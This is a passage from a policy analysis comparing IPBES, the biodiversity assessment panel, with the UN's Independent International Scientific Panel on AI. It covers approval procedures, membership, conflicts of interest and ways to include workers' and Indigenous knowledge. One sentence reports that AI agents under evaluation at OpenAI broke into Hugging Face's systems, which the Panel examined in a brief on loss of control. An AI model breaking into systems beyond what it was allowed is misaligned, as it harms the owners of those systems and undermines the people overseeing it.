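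The match between drivers and targets is weaker evidence of IPBES's influence than it appears, because the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had named much the same five drivers in 2005 and the parties' previous targets, agreed in 2010, had dealt with them. IPBES supplied newer evidence and a ranking of the drivers. It also made the list harder to bargain over, since a negotiator who wanted to drop pollution would have had to argue against a summary that IPBES's member governments had approved.

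The wording on Indigenous peoples is harder to trace, because several groups were pressing for similar language.

| Global Assessment, 2019 | Kunming-Montreal framework, 2022 | Other possible origins |
|---|---|---|
| Around a million species face extinction | The background section quotes the estimate | None, since the parties name the assessment |
| Five direct drivers of decline | Targets 1 to 8 cover all five | The Millennium Assessment and the targets of 2010 |
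| Nature is declining more slowly on Indigenous peoples' land | Indigenous peoples and local communities are "custodians of biodiversity" | Indigenous organisations' own campaigns |
| Recognising land rights and seeking consent help communities to look after nature | Target 3 calls for respect for rights over traditional territories, and the framework refers twice to consent | The UN declaration of 2007 and lobbying at the talks |

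Target 3 commits governments to conserving at least 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. It also refers to Indigenous territories, whereas the equivalent 2010 target did not mention Indigenous peoples. IPBES published its finding about Indigenous lands between the two targets, but Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, credits Indigenous leaders from seven regions of the world, who "worked tirelessly" for such wording. The organisation counts 20 references to Indigenous peoples in the framework and eight to traditional knowledge. The convention itself has required respect for traditional knowledge since 1992.

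The two influences may well have reinforced each other. An Indigenous delegate who asked for land rights in Target 3 could point out that governments had already accepted, at IPBES, that nature was doing better on Indigenous land. Showing that this happened would require successive drafts of the target, or negotiators' accounts of who cited IPBES and when. The final text clearly credits IPBES for the extinction figure, but IPBES deserves only part of the credit for the rights language.

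Agreeing on a text is also easier than carrying it out. In the decision that adopted the framework, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity only reaffirmed an "expectation" that governments would respect the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The ICCA Consortium, a network for land conserved by such communities, welcomed the references to rights but called the outcome "far from perfect". Paul (2026) reported in *COP17 Celebrates Indigenous Leaders Amid Demand for Greater Inclusion in Biodiversity Decisions* that Indigenous representatives at the parties' October 2026 meeting in Yerevan advised negotiators and joined the groups that worked on texts, but still demanded a greater part in decisions. David Obura, the coral reef ecologist who chairs IPBES, told Carbon Brief in *IPBES chair Dr David Obura* (2026) that governments would not act fast enough to halt the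 decline of every ecosystem by 2030.

National governments have used IPBES's work in more modest ways. According to Stott and colleagues, the European Union updated its list of invasive species after IPBES assessments. Japanese officials cite the assessments when they seek cabinet approval for the national biodiversity plan, and South Korea's National Institute of Ecology uses the findings to develop projects for ministries. These examples come from a database in which officials and stakeholders had recorded 617 uses by October 2025. Reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows how many governments read a report without acting on it. The European list is the most impressive example because it led to legal restrictions on trading and keeping the listed species.

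### What two external reviews found

IPBES has twice asked outsiders to judge its work. The first panel, which had ten members and finished in early 2019, drew on an internal review, an online survey, interviews, focus groups, and two commissioned studies of media coverage and publications. *The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (2020) discloses that IPBES paid the International Science Council to support the work. The panel reported about two months before governments approved the Global Assessment, so its verdict on policy influence doesn't cover IPBES's best-known report.

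The panel praised IPBES's commitment to Indigenous and local knowledge but found that science still received "pre-eminent treatment". IPBES's *Review of the effectiveness of the administrative and scientific functions* (2019) records "important advances but also significant frustrations" in its dealings with Indigenous peoples and local communities. The panel also noticed that, as a side effect of the rules on balance, governments had often nominated groups of experts that were well balanced by region, and to some extent by gender, but lacked important disciplines and skills.

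The panel thought it too early to draw definite conclusions about IPBES's influence on policy, but it identified several obstacles. IPBES tended to treat a report as the end of the work and to assume that knowledge would have influence simply by existing. Natural scientists dominated the teams that set the questions. The reports paid too little attention to whether existing policies worked, and most covered areas much larger than those officials manage, though the pollination assessment did not. As a result, the summaries were often too general for a government to act on at home, even if they helped its diplomats abroad.

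None of these obstacles comes from including too many kinds of knowledge, and the panel wanted more kinds of people involved, especially policy specialists and people who manage land and wildlife. Governments responded at the Plenary that May. IISD's *IPBES 7 Adopts Global Assessment, Work Programme up to 2030* lists supporting policy, communicating and engaging, and improving the platform's effectiveness among the new work programme's objectives.

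The second review, by Stott and colleagues, shows how much remained to be done. Its twelve panel members, all volunteers nominated by IPBES's member governments, worked from March to October 2025. They analysed 195 survey responses, heard from more than 110 people in interviews and focus groups, and observed meetings. Of the survey respondents, 89 per cent agreed that IPBES recognises and respects ILK, but only about 60 per cent thought that it chose experts in a transparent, balanced and inclusive way. The score for including the social sciences and humanities was lower still.

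The make-up of the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees IPBES's evidence, helps explain the lower scores. IPBES had included other knowledge systems much less on the panel than in the evidence. Of the panel's 25 members at the time, 24 had a background in the natural sciences, two had expertise in ILK and eight were women. According to Stott and colleagues, no one from an Indigenous people or local community had yet served on the panel or held one of IPBES's fellowships for new experts.

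The 2025 review also contains the most direct evidence that IPBES's approach can reduce its usefulness. Some respondents said that the assessments follow IPBES's own conceptual framework and terminology so closely that treaty bodies have to translate them before use. IPBES adopted some of these terms, such as "nature's contributions to people", to include more outlooks. But any body with its own framework would have its own terms, so the complaint is as much about house style as about pluralism. Treaty bodies also had difficulty using the assessments because the summaries were long and academic, and reports did not always arrive when needed.

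Stott and colleagues warned, however, that local people may find a product less appealing and harder to act on if they had little part in making it. The panel gave no measured example of either effect. Its survey went mainly to people who already followed IPBES, and some groups, such as the Pacific island states, hardly appear in it.

At the Manchester session in February 2026, governments welcomed the review but discussed its substance only briefly. They asked the Bureau and the Expert Panel for a costed plan by the next session, in the second half of 2027. They also put off commissioning another assessment, partly to give more attention to using existing ones. Obura told Carbon Brief that governments find the reports hard to read and constantly ask for help with them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the Latin American and Caribbean group wanted shorter summaries in simpler language.

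In December 2024, governments approved a plan for the second global assessment that devotes one of its five chapters to different knowledge systems and the role of Indigenous peoples and local communities, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Governments have not asked IPBES to drop plural knowledge to make its reports easier to use.

### The withdrawal of the United States

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations as soon as possible. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists IPBES among 35 bodies outside the United Nations. It followed a review by Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The only reason it gives for leaving the 66 organisations is that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States".

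The administration's public explanations were equally general. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) accuses many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" and complains of wasted money. Rubio's statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, objects to "DEI mandates" (rules on diversity, equity and inclusion), campaigns for gender equity and "climate orthodoxy".

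The administration's hostility to climate policy and to international institutions is enough to explain its decision to leave IPBES. Neither the order nor the White House's explanation mentions Indigenous knowledge, and the only specific reference to IPBES is its name on the list. The list also includes the IPCC, which has done far less to include other knowledge systems, as well as an advisory committee on cotton and a study group on lead and zinc. The administration evidently did not need an objection to pluralism to leave a body like IPBES. Such an objection may still have played a minor role, because the order doesn't reproduce what Rubio's review found about each organisation. IPBES seeks balance by region and gender and gives special attention to Indigenous peoples, which might be disliked by someone who shares the complaint about diversity.

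The withdrawal is also poor evidence of how Americans judged IPBES's findings. Media India Group reported Obura as saying that US decision-makers had been among the most frequent users of those findings. The United States has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty through which the Global Assessment had most of its formal effect.

IPBES had received no formal notice of the US withdrawal when the news broke, according to Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies*. By its Manchester session, IPBES was working without US government delegates, though American academics still attended. The withdrawal left a budget shortfall. France promised an extra €300,000, Japan $200,000 and the United Kingdom £500,000. Membership was growing at the same time. IPBES welcomed Malta, Cyprus, Rwanda, Iceland and Poland as new members at the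 session, and Slovenia joined on the last day, so all 27 EU countries now belong.

### The comparison with the IPCC

Some of the people Stott and colleagues interviewed thought that work for the IPCC had more visibility and impact than work for IPBES. If they are right, the reason might be that the IPCC draws on a narrower range of knowledge, so governments reading its reports meet fewer unfamiliar ideas about what counts as evidence. Carmona and colleagues concluded in 2026 that Indigenous knowledge remains marginal in IPCC assessments despite some progress.

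The IPCC has faced political trouble despite its narrower approach, as the American order shows. Governments at IPBES also fight over subjects other than Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK). In Manchester, some delegations wanted to remove mentions of climate change from the business assessment, though the evidence on that subject comes mainly from conventional science. The IPCC has also recognised IPBES's work with Indigenous peoples and local communities, so it could learn from IPBES in this area.

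IPBES and the IPCC differ in at least four other ways that could explain a gap in influence. One is that governments can count emissions in tonnes and state a climate goal in degrees. Biodiversity has no such common measure, because a hectare of restored bog in Norway cannot replace a hectare of reef in Kenya. Even Obura, speaking about coral, relied on the IPCC's temperature scale, saying that the world would lose 70 to 90 per cent of its reefs at 1.5°C of warming and 90 to 99 per cent at 2°C. The Global Assessment's most quoted finding, the million species, is a single number, which fits this explanation.

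National governments also have most of the control over nature, which had already slowed the talks on founding IPBES. A forestry ministry needs to know which forests to protect and what that would cost, and it cannot get this information from a global summary. These problems would hold back a purely scientific IPBES just as much.

IPBES also started late. Governments created the IPCC in 1988, four years before they signed the climate convention, whereas the biodiversity convention was twenty years old when IPBES began. By then the convention had its own scientific advisory body and established ways of working. If lateness is the main problem, IPBES's influence should grow as treaty bodies get used to it. The Global Assessment's place in the 2022 framework is an encouraging sign.

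The fourth difference is that IPBES has a fraction of the money that comparable programmes such as the IPCC have. It spends $7 million to $8 million a year, but in recent years it has taken in only $4 million to $7 million. About 20 members contribute regularly. Stott and colleagues expected its reserve of about $10 million to run out around 2028. With more money, IPBES could adapt its findings for individual countries, which both review panels thought necessary. This explanation partly overlaps with pluralism, because IPBES spends money on dialogue workshops, travel and translation that it could spend on helping governments use its reports.

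Nobody can directly measure how including plural knowledge has affected IPBES's influence, because there is no version of IPBES without it. Governments were willing to build a global agreement partly on an assessment that used ILK throughout, but it is unknown whether they would have done more or less with one that left ILK out. Comparing IPBES's own reports would not settle the question either. The 2022 assessment of wild species gave ILK more attention than the Global Assessment did, but it had a narrower subject and came out too late to shape most of the negotiations on the framework.

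Comparing findings within one report would be fairer, because they would share the same date, budget and publicity. A researcher could take key messages of similar prominence, some based largely on Indigenous and local knowledge and others on conventional science, and check whether each appears in treaty decisions and national plans. IPBES is about to collect some of the necessary data, because one of its new indicators is the number of policies that refer to its assessments or apply their findings. IPBES would only have to record which finding each policy used.

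## The scientific panels on AI and the groups asking to be heard

Governments have a much smaller role in the UN's scientific panel on AI than in IPBES. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, in August 2025 to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Member states appoint its 40 experts but do not approve what they write. The International AI Safety Report, an older project with a narrower subject, also leaves the content to its experts. A trade union or Indigenous organisation that wants to change a sentence in either report has to persuade the experts, because no government delegation can insist on the change on its behalf.

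### A panel without government approval

Under the UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN AI Panel is to produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Panel may also publish shorter thematic briefs. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for governments and other stakeholders. The Panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

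The co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI report to the General Assembly up to twice a year, and governments can comment then. The resolution contains no procedure for approving a report, line by line or as a whole, and according to the Panel's *FAQ*, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which handles logistics and gives other help at the Panel's request.

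The rules on members' interests changed during the negotiations. A draft from the UN (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next draft from the UN (2025) made disclosure compulsory but left out the words "actual, potential and perceived". Under the final text, members must keep disclosing financial, professional and personal interests for as long as they serve. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these declarations or specify what should happen when a member has a conflict.

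The Secretary-General invited applications in September and October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* asked for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", which included ethics, rights and AI's effects on society and the economy. A sociologist of work could have applied, but a warehouse worker whose tasks had been assigned by an algorithm for ten years would have had little to put on the form. The list of fields does not mention Indigenous knowledge. Applicants had to write in English, and members receive no pay.

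In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint everyone on the Secretary-General's list, for terms ending in February 2029. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the member nominated by Russia because of his role at a state-owned bank.

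On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Who the forty members are

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 19 women and 21 men. Grouping the people listed in its *Panel Members* by nationality and UN region gives 15 from western Europe and others (the group that includes North America and Australia), ten from Asia-Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from eastern Europe. This is a better balance than among the leaders of IPBES's business assessment. As at IPBES, though, nationality is an incomplete measure, since four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America.

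According to their biographies, 29 of the members work mainly at universities or other research bodies, and seven work at companies. Four of those seven work for large American firms: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member works for a non-profit health organisation, and Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler. The other two members' biographies name no employer.

Most members are computer scientists or engineers. The clearest exceptions are Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the economist Leslie Teo, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights in digital settings. No biography mentions a trade union, an Indigenous people or research on labour. The biographies are only a few sentences long, so they may omit some of the members' ties. But the UN presents the Panel as including civil society, so it would have had good reason to mention any link with organised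 labour.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. The report describes more than 60 online meetings and a three-day in-person meeting in Madrid in April (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and reported to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including its human rights office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO. None came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which unions and employers vote alongside governments.

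The members affirmed "broad" agreement with the findings, though none had to endorse every point. Their account of the process doesn't mention public comment on a draft. They describe the first report as a foundation for later, wider consultation with outside experts.

Like an IPBES assessment, the report synthesizes existing research and contains no new data. The Panel took a fairly broad view of what counts as research. Its 386 references include journal articles, preprints, news stories and companies' own web pages. One passage relies on a mother's testimony to the US Congress about the death of her 14-year-old son, who had confided in a chatbot. The Panel was willing to use the account of someone directly affected, at least when a legislature had recorded it. By the same practice, it could cite a union's survey of its members, but someone on the Panel would have to know about the survey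 and think it worth including.

### What the Panel found about work and affected groups

The Panel could not draw a clear conclusion about AI and jobs. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel took this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young people in particular occupations, while the Panel elsewhere describes the Danish results as macroeconomic, so part of the difference may come from whom the researchers counted.

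Forecasts differ even more. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60 per cent towards zero. The Panel considers the main unresolved question to be who gains and what happens to workers and developing economies. It also warns that companies may blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

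The passage on missing evidence may be the most useful to labour groups. Economic studies of AI concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The Panel warns that policies based on these studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It also says the AI supply chain, including data collection and labelling, needs more investigation.

The Panel discusses exclusion and harm mainly by language, region, sex and age. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers train and test AI on only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence meant for a patient. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. Most people depicted in deepfake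 pornography are women.

The Panel recommends investment, public data sets and new tests for neglected languages, but the people concerned may see these remedies differently. An Indigenous people might welcome a translation tool but object to putting recordings of its elders in a public data set, where any company could use them. The CARE principles, which IPBES asks its authors to follow, include a community's authority to control its data. The Panel says that inclusive AI requires changes in who owns and governs the systems, but a public data set could improve a company's product while weakening the community's control.

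The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has promised its first comprehensive report for 2027. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Panel has also promised further consultations, but its FAQ does not explain how an outside group can join them.

### The International AI Safety Report

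The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in the United Kingdom, commissioned a separate series of reports, which Bengio chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can perform many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel.

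| | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | UN General Assembly | Countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Experts | 40 appointed members | More than 100 contributors |
| Part played by governments | They appoint members and can comment in the General Assembly | They nominate advisers |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
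| Who decides the content | The members | The chair and the independent experts |

This difference in scope matters to people who work under older or simpler systems. A program that only sets warehouse shifts is not general-purpose AI, so it falls outside the Safety Report. The UN AI Panel's wider mandate allows it to assess such a program, but its first report also focused mainly on general-purpose systems, so the Panel has so far done less for these workers than it could.

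The two projects also share people and sources. Bengio and three other members of the UN AI Panel helped write the Safety Report, as did Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel cites the Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma," in which governments that wait for firm evidence about AI may get it too late to act. When both reports reach the same conclusion, they therefore do not count as two independent confirmations of it.

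### Seats, evidence, agenda and review

In late 2024, before the UN AI Panel existed, the UN sent out a public questionnaire on the Panel's design. The AI Policy Lab (2025), a research group at Umeå University in Sweden, was among those that replied. Researchers and governments have since made demands about who sits on the Panel, what evidence it uses, what it studies and who checks its drafts. They do not speak for unions, data workers or Indigenous organisations, which may want different things.

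To see what these demands would mean for such a group, suppose an association of data workers in Nairobi wants the Panel to examine its members' pay and the strain of viewing violent material. The members label images and check chatbots' answers for AI companies abroad.

The association might first want a seat on the Panel. Governments have mostly discussed seats in terms of countries. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77 and China, called for their fair inclusion in AI governance, and Iran said their voice "must be heard". They have a strong case, since 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, according to figures the Panel cites. But a Kenyan computer scientist on the Panel might not know much about data workers in Kenya.

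*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written during the negotiations, came closer to what the association needs. It proposed one advisory council for industry and another for civil society. Each would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft, and could add footnotes to the final report if all its members agreed. The General Assembly created neither council. The unanimity rule would also have been a serious limit, because the data workers would have shared their council with groups that had other priorities, and a single objection could have blocked their footnote.

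The appointed members are due to serve until 2029. The Panel could consult the association informally at any time, but the association has no right to a meeting.

The association may find it easier to influence the Panel's evidence than its membership. The association has contracts, pay records and members' accounts of their work, which bear on the supply chain that the Panel wants to understand better, but it has no obvious way to submit them. In its FAQ answer on how stakeholders can engage, the Panel says only that it may form working groups and consult experts informally. The association's best option is probably to publish its own report or work with a university, and then bring the result to a Panel member's attention.

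AI companies have less trouble getting their evidence used. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this. Some reliance is unavoidable, because only the companies can see inside their most advanced systems. The same reasoning supports hearing from the data workers, who know things about labelling that an outside researcher would struggle to learn.

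The agenda is harder for outsiders to influence. Tucker and colleagues at the AI Policy Lab asked why the *Preliminary Report* gave so much prominence to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and covered the harms and inequalities of existing systems in less depth. They noticed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members, whose integrity they did not question. They wanted the Panel to publish its method for choosing and ranking topics.

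Their criticism is somewhat overstated, since the report has substantial sections on human rights, languages, children and the economy. Some of these sections match Panel members' interests. Livingstone studies children's rights, and Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded a group that works on AI for African languages. If members' interests shape the coverage, labour is at a disadvantage, because nobody on the Panel appears to specialise in it.

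The Panel's first thematic brief gives the critics more support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced it on 21 September. The brief examined how, that summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The choice was sensible because the incident was new and serious. But the possible subjects the Panel had listed in July included the environment, child safety and financial markets, and not work. The association could raise data labelling at the Global Dialogue, whose outcomes the Panel has promised to take into account. It could also ask Kenya to raise it in the General Assembly.

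Several demands concern review. Before the Panel's first meeting, the United Kingdom urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. After the first report, Tucker and colleagues asked for summaries of meetings, records of submitted evidence and responses to experts' comments. They also wanted the Panel to show where its members disagree and how strong the evidence is for each position. The Panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but its report mostly gives one agreed account.

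Outside review would also catch plain mistakes. According to the report's chapter on the economy, about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary repeats the figure but changes the comparison year to 1945 and omits that it refers to the United States. Neither error changes the argument much, but a labour historian would probably have noticed both. More important, the data workers could have said whether the Panel's definition of a good job, with fair pay, autonomy and social dignity, covers what their own jobs lack.

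### Independence from companies and from governments

Tucker and colleagues' main complaint is that the Panel has not shown how it protects its independence. The *Preliminary Report* names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts, any conditions, or declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this is not evidence that donors or companies control the Panel. They recommended publishing every member's interests, setting up a committee that could exclude members from topics on which they have a conflict, and pooling donations so that no government's money supports a particular report. They also wanted to separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates it has its own policies to promote.

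In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. These ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but they make it harder for the Panel to ask for trust without publishing its members' declarations of interest.

The four members who work at large American technology firms raise a similar problem. They make up a tenth of the Panel, too few to control it, but it matters which passages they write, as it did with the pesticide makers' employees on IPBES's pollination assessment. The UN AI Panel credits its report to all 40 members jointly, so readers cannot tell whether a company's employee worked on a passage about that company.

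Tucker and colleagues also worried about government influence. They pointed out that member states appoint the experts and that the Panel's deadlines follow a political calendar, and they thought it unclear whether states could filter its reports. The FAQ and the resolution largely settle that last point, because neither gives governments any power over the text.

Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argued that scientific advice needs both credibility and political legitimacy, and that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policy. Oweke had represented the bloc of developing countries in the negotiations. He reported that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel, whereas countries of the global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting text was vague and did not set out how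 the Panel should make its rules, so the members had to invent their procedures while writing their first report.

Morse and colleagues had proposed much closer ties. Under their plan, a council of 40 elected member states would have approved each annual report. Any state could have added a dissenting footnote, and two thirds of the council could have changed the wording. They expected governments that had helped approve a report to take it more seriously.

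Their argument is the best case that the Panel's greater weakness is its thin ties to governments. No government has accepted any sentence in the *Preliminary Report*, so a minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the view of 40 scientists. IPBES's member governments cannot disown a summary so easily. A council would also have given some developing countries a formal say over a report that otherwise depends on who happens to be on the Panel.

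An approval step would have had drawbacks, however. The Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident within months, which would have been difficult if 40 states had first negotiated the wording. Countries home to the leading AI companies would have had a vote on passages about those companies. Morse and colleagues wanted the council to include leading AI countries as a norm, and one of those countries, the United States, objects to the Panel's existence.

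For now, the ties to industry and donors are the more urgent problem. They have already damaged the Panel's reputation, and the members could publish their own declarations without permission. Distance from governments will matter more once there are findings and governments have had time to use or ignore them.

The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the Panel. Developing countries could then ask again for a formal role, and groups such as the Nairobi association could press a friendly government to propose a civil society council or a public comment period.

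## Would IPBES's methods work for an AI panel?

Laboratory tests and benchmarks measure how well an AI system performs set tasks, but they show little about what happens when a company uses one to decide drivers' pay, or about the people who label its training data. Drivers and data labelers learn some of this at work, and several recent studies have collected what they know.

### What workers and communities know

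The most informative of these studies began because Uber drivers in the United Kingdom suspected that the company was taking more of each fare. Uber had taken a fixed 25 per cent until early 2023, when it brought in "dynamic pricing". Under this system, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately, according to a formula the company does not fully disclose. The app no longer showed drivers what passengers had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

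Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, on *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. British law entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds on them. The researchers pooled records of 1.5 million trips from 258 drivers who had used this right. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure.

The drivers were partly right. Uber's mean cut was still 25 per cent, as the company had maintained, but its median cut had risen to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half the fare. The mean stayed at 25 per cent because Uber lost money on other trips. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and counting the time drivers spend waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Without waiting time, which Uber prefers to leave out, pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Drivers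 who saw both measures on a graph used the phrase "the real line" for the one that included waiting time.

The drivers were volunteers and may have had more complaints than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in the country. Passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed, so the study cannot establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Organisers in the United States have collected similar records on a smaller scale. *FairFare* (2025) covers 76,625 rides by 45 drivers.

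Data workers label material for AI systems or remove violent content from social media, usually for outsourcing firms. Five officers of the African Content Moderators Union co-authored *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025). Their experience helped the team trace firms that change their names or describe the work as "call centre services". The team found 17 firms, with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, and surveyed 81 current and former workers. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

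These answers come mostly from former workers in Kenya and cannot represent the continent. The map also has errors. It lists more than three million employees for one outsourcing firm, an implausible figure that an outside reviewer would probably have questioned.

Other studies explain how a system works in practice but not how common it is. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, spent two years studying Amazon warehouses, observed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. They found gaps between the labour that Amazon's tracking system recorded and the labour people actually did, and somebody had to resolve those gaps by hand.

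Surveys are better for measuring how common such systems are. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), algorithms set the schedules of 24 per cent of workers in the European Union and assign tasks to 21 per cent. The survey covered more than 70,000 workers, according to the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). Respondents rated AI's effect on their work rather positively, which is a useful check on studies that recruit through unions and campaign groups.

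For Indigenous peoples, much of the recent work concerns control over data. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) explains data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples' own laws and institutions should govern data about them and their territories. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, demanded that AI repositories delete material taken from it improperly. A benchmark might show that a model translates an Algonquian language well without revealing that the model learned from a dictionary whose keepers had refused permission.

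### How far the comparison with ILK holds

IPBES designed its methods for Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK). Workers' knowledge of AI differs from ILK in several ways that affect which methods would transfer.

| | ILK | Workers' knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | A people or community | Individuals, until they compare notes |
| How old it is | Often generations, though it keeps changing | Months or a few years |
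| What it is about | A territory and its living things | A workplace, an employer or an app |
| How holders check it | Experiments, recognised experts, collective questioning | Comparing experiences and pay, sometimes with company records |
| Legal rights behind it | Self-determination, land rights and consent | Labour law and, in some countries, rights to personal data |

The two kinds of knowledge are most alike in how people acquire them. A herder and a driver both learn from daily contact with something that outsiders see only occasionally, and both may notice changes that nobody designed an instrument to record. Experts have also tended to dismiss both kinds of knowledge as anecdote, as American regulators did with the beekeepers' evidence on pesticides.

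Workers find it harder than communities do to turn what they know into shared knowledge, because an employer may forbid them to tell anyone, while a community can decide together what to tell outsiders. In the African survey, 42 of 63 respondents listed strict confidentiality agreements among their problems. Workers find ways around these restrictions. For example, a Venezuelan data worker who made a film about her job checked its content with colleagues she knew through Facebook and WhatsApp groups.

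Workers' knowledge can also go out of date quickly. An Uber driver may spend years learning which trips pay well, then lose the benefit when the company changes its formula. Binns and colleagues tested this by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. The results were erratic, though, since a model trained on 2019 trips predicted 2024 pay quite well. Even so, a panel would have to record when such knowledge was gathered and update it often. An annual report suits that better than an IPBES assessment, which usually takes several years.

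The greatest difference is in validation. The multiple evidence base leaves ILK holders to check their own claims, but the drivers wanted someone else to test their suspicion against Uber's records, and the test made their case stronger and more precise. An AI panel should check workers' claims against records where they exist, and rely on workers' own checks mainly for things nobody recorded, such as how a supervisor reacts when the software makes a mistake.

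The legal comparison is weakest for workers and strongest for Indigenous peoples. A union can demand to be heard, but it has no recognised right to stop a panel from assessing its industry. An Indigenous people whose recordings go into a language model has the same claim to consent as one whose plant knowledge goes into an IPBES chapter, so IPBES's consent rules could apply with little change. According to *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), one organisation that keeps data on missing and murdered Indigenous people gives access only to those who can show they will handle it responsibly and in line with Indigenous values. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) also cites separate Māori and Sámi principles, so a panel could not settle the terms of consent by consulting one organisation.

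### A chapter on AI at work in twelve months

Suppose the UN AI Panel takes a chapter on AI at work for its annual report through IPBES's four phases of framing, synthesis, review and return. Framing might take two months, a public call for evidence five, writing three, review two, revision one and return one. That adds up to fourteen months, and the call alone would take about 42 per cent of the year.

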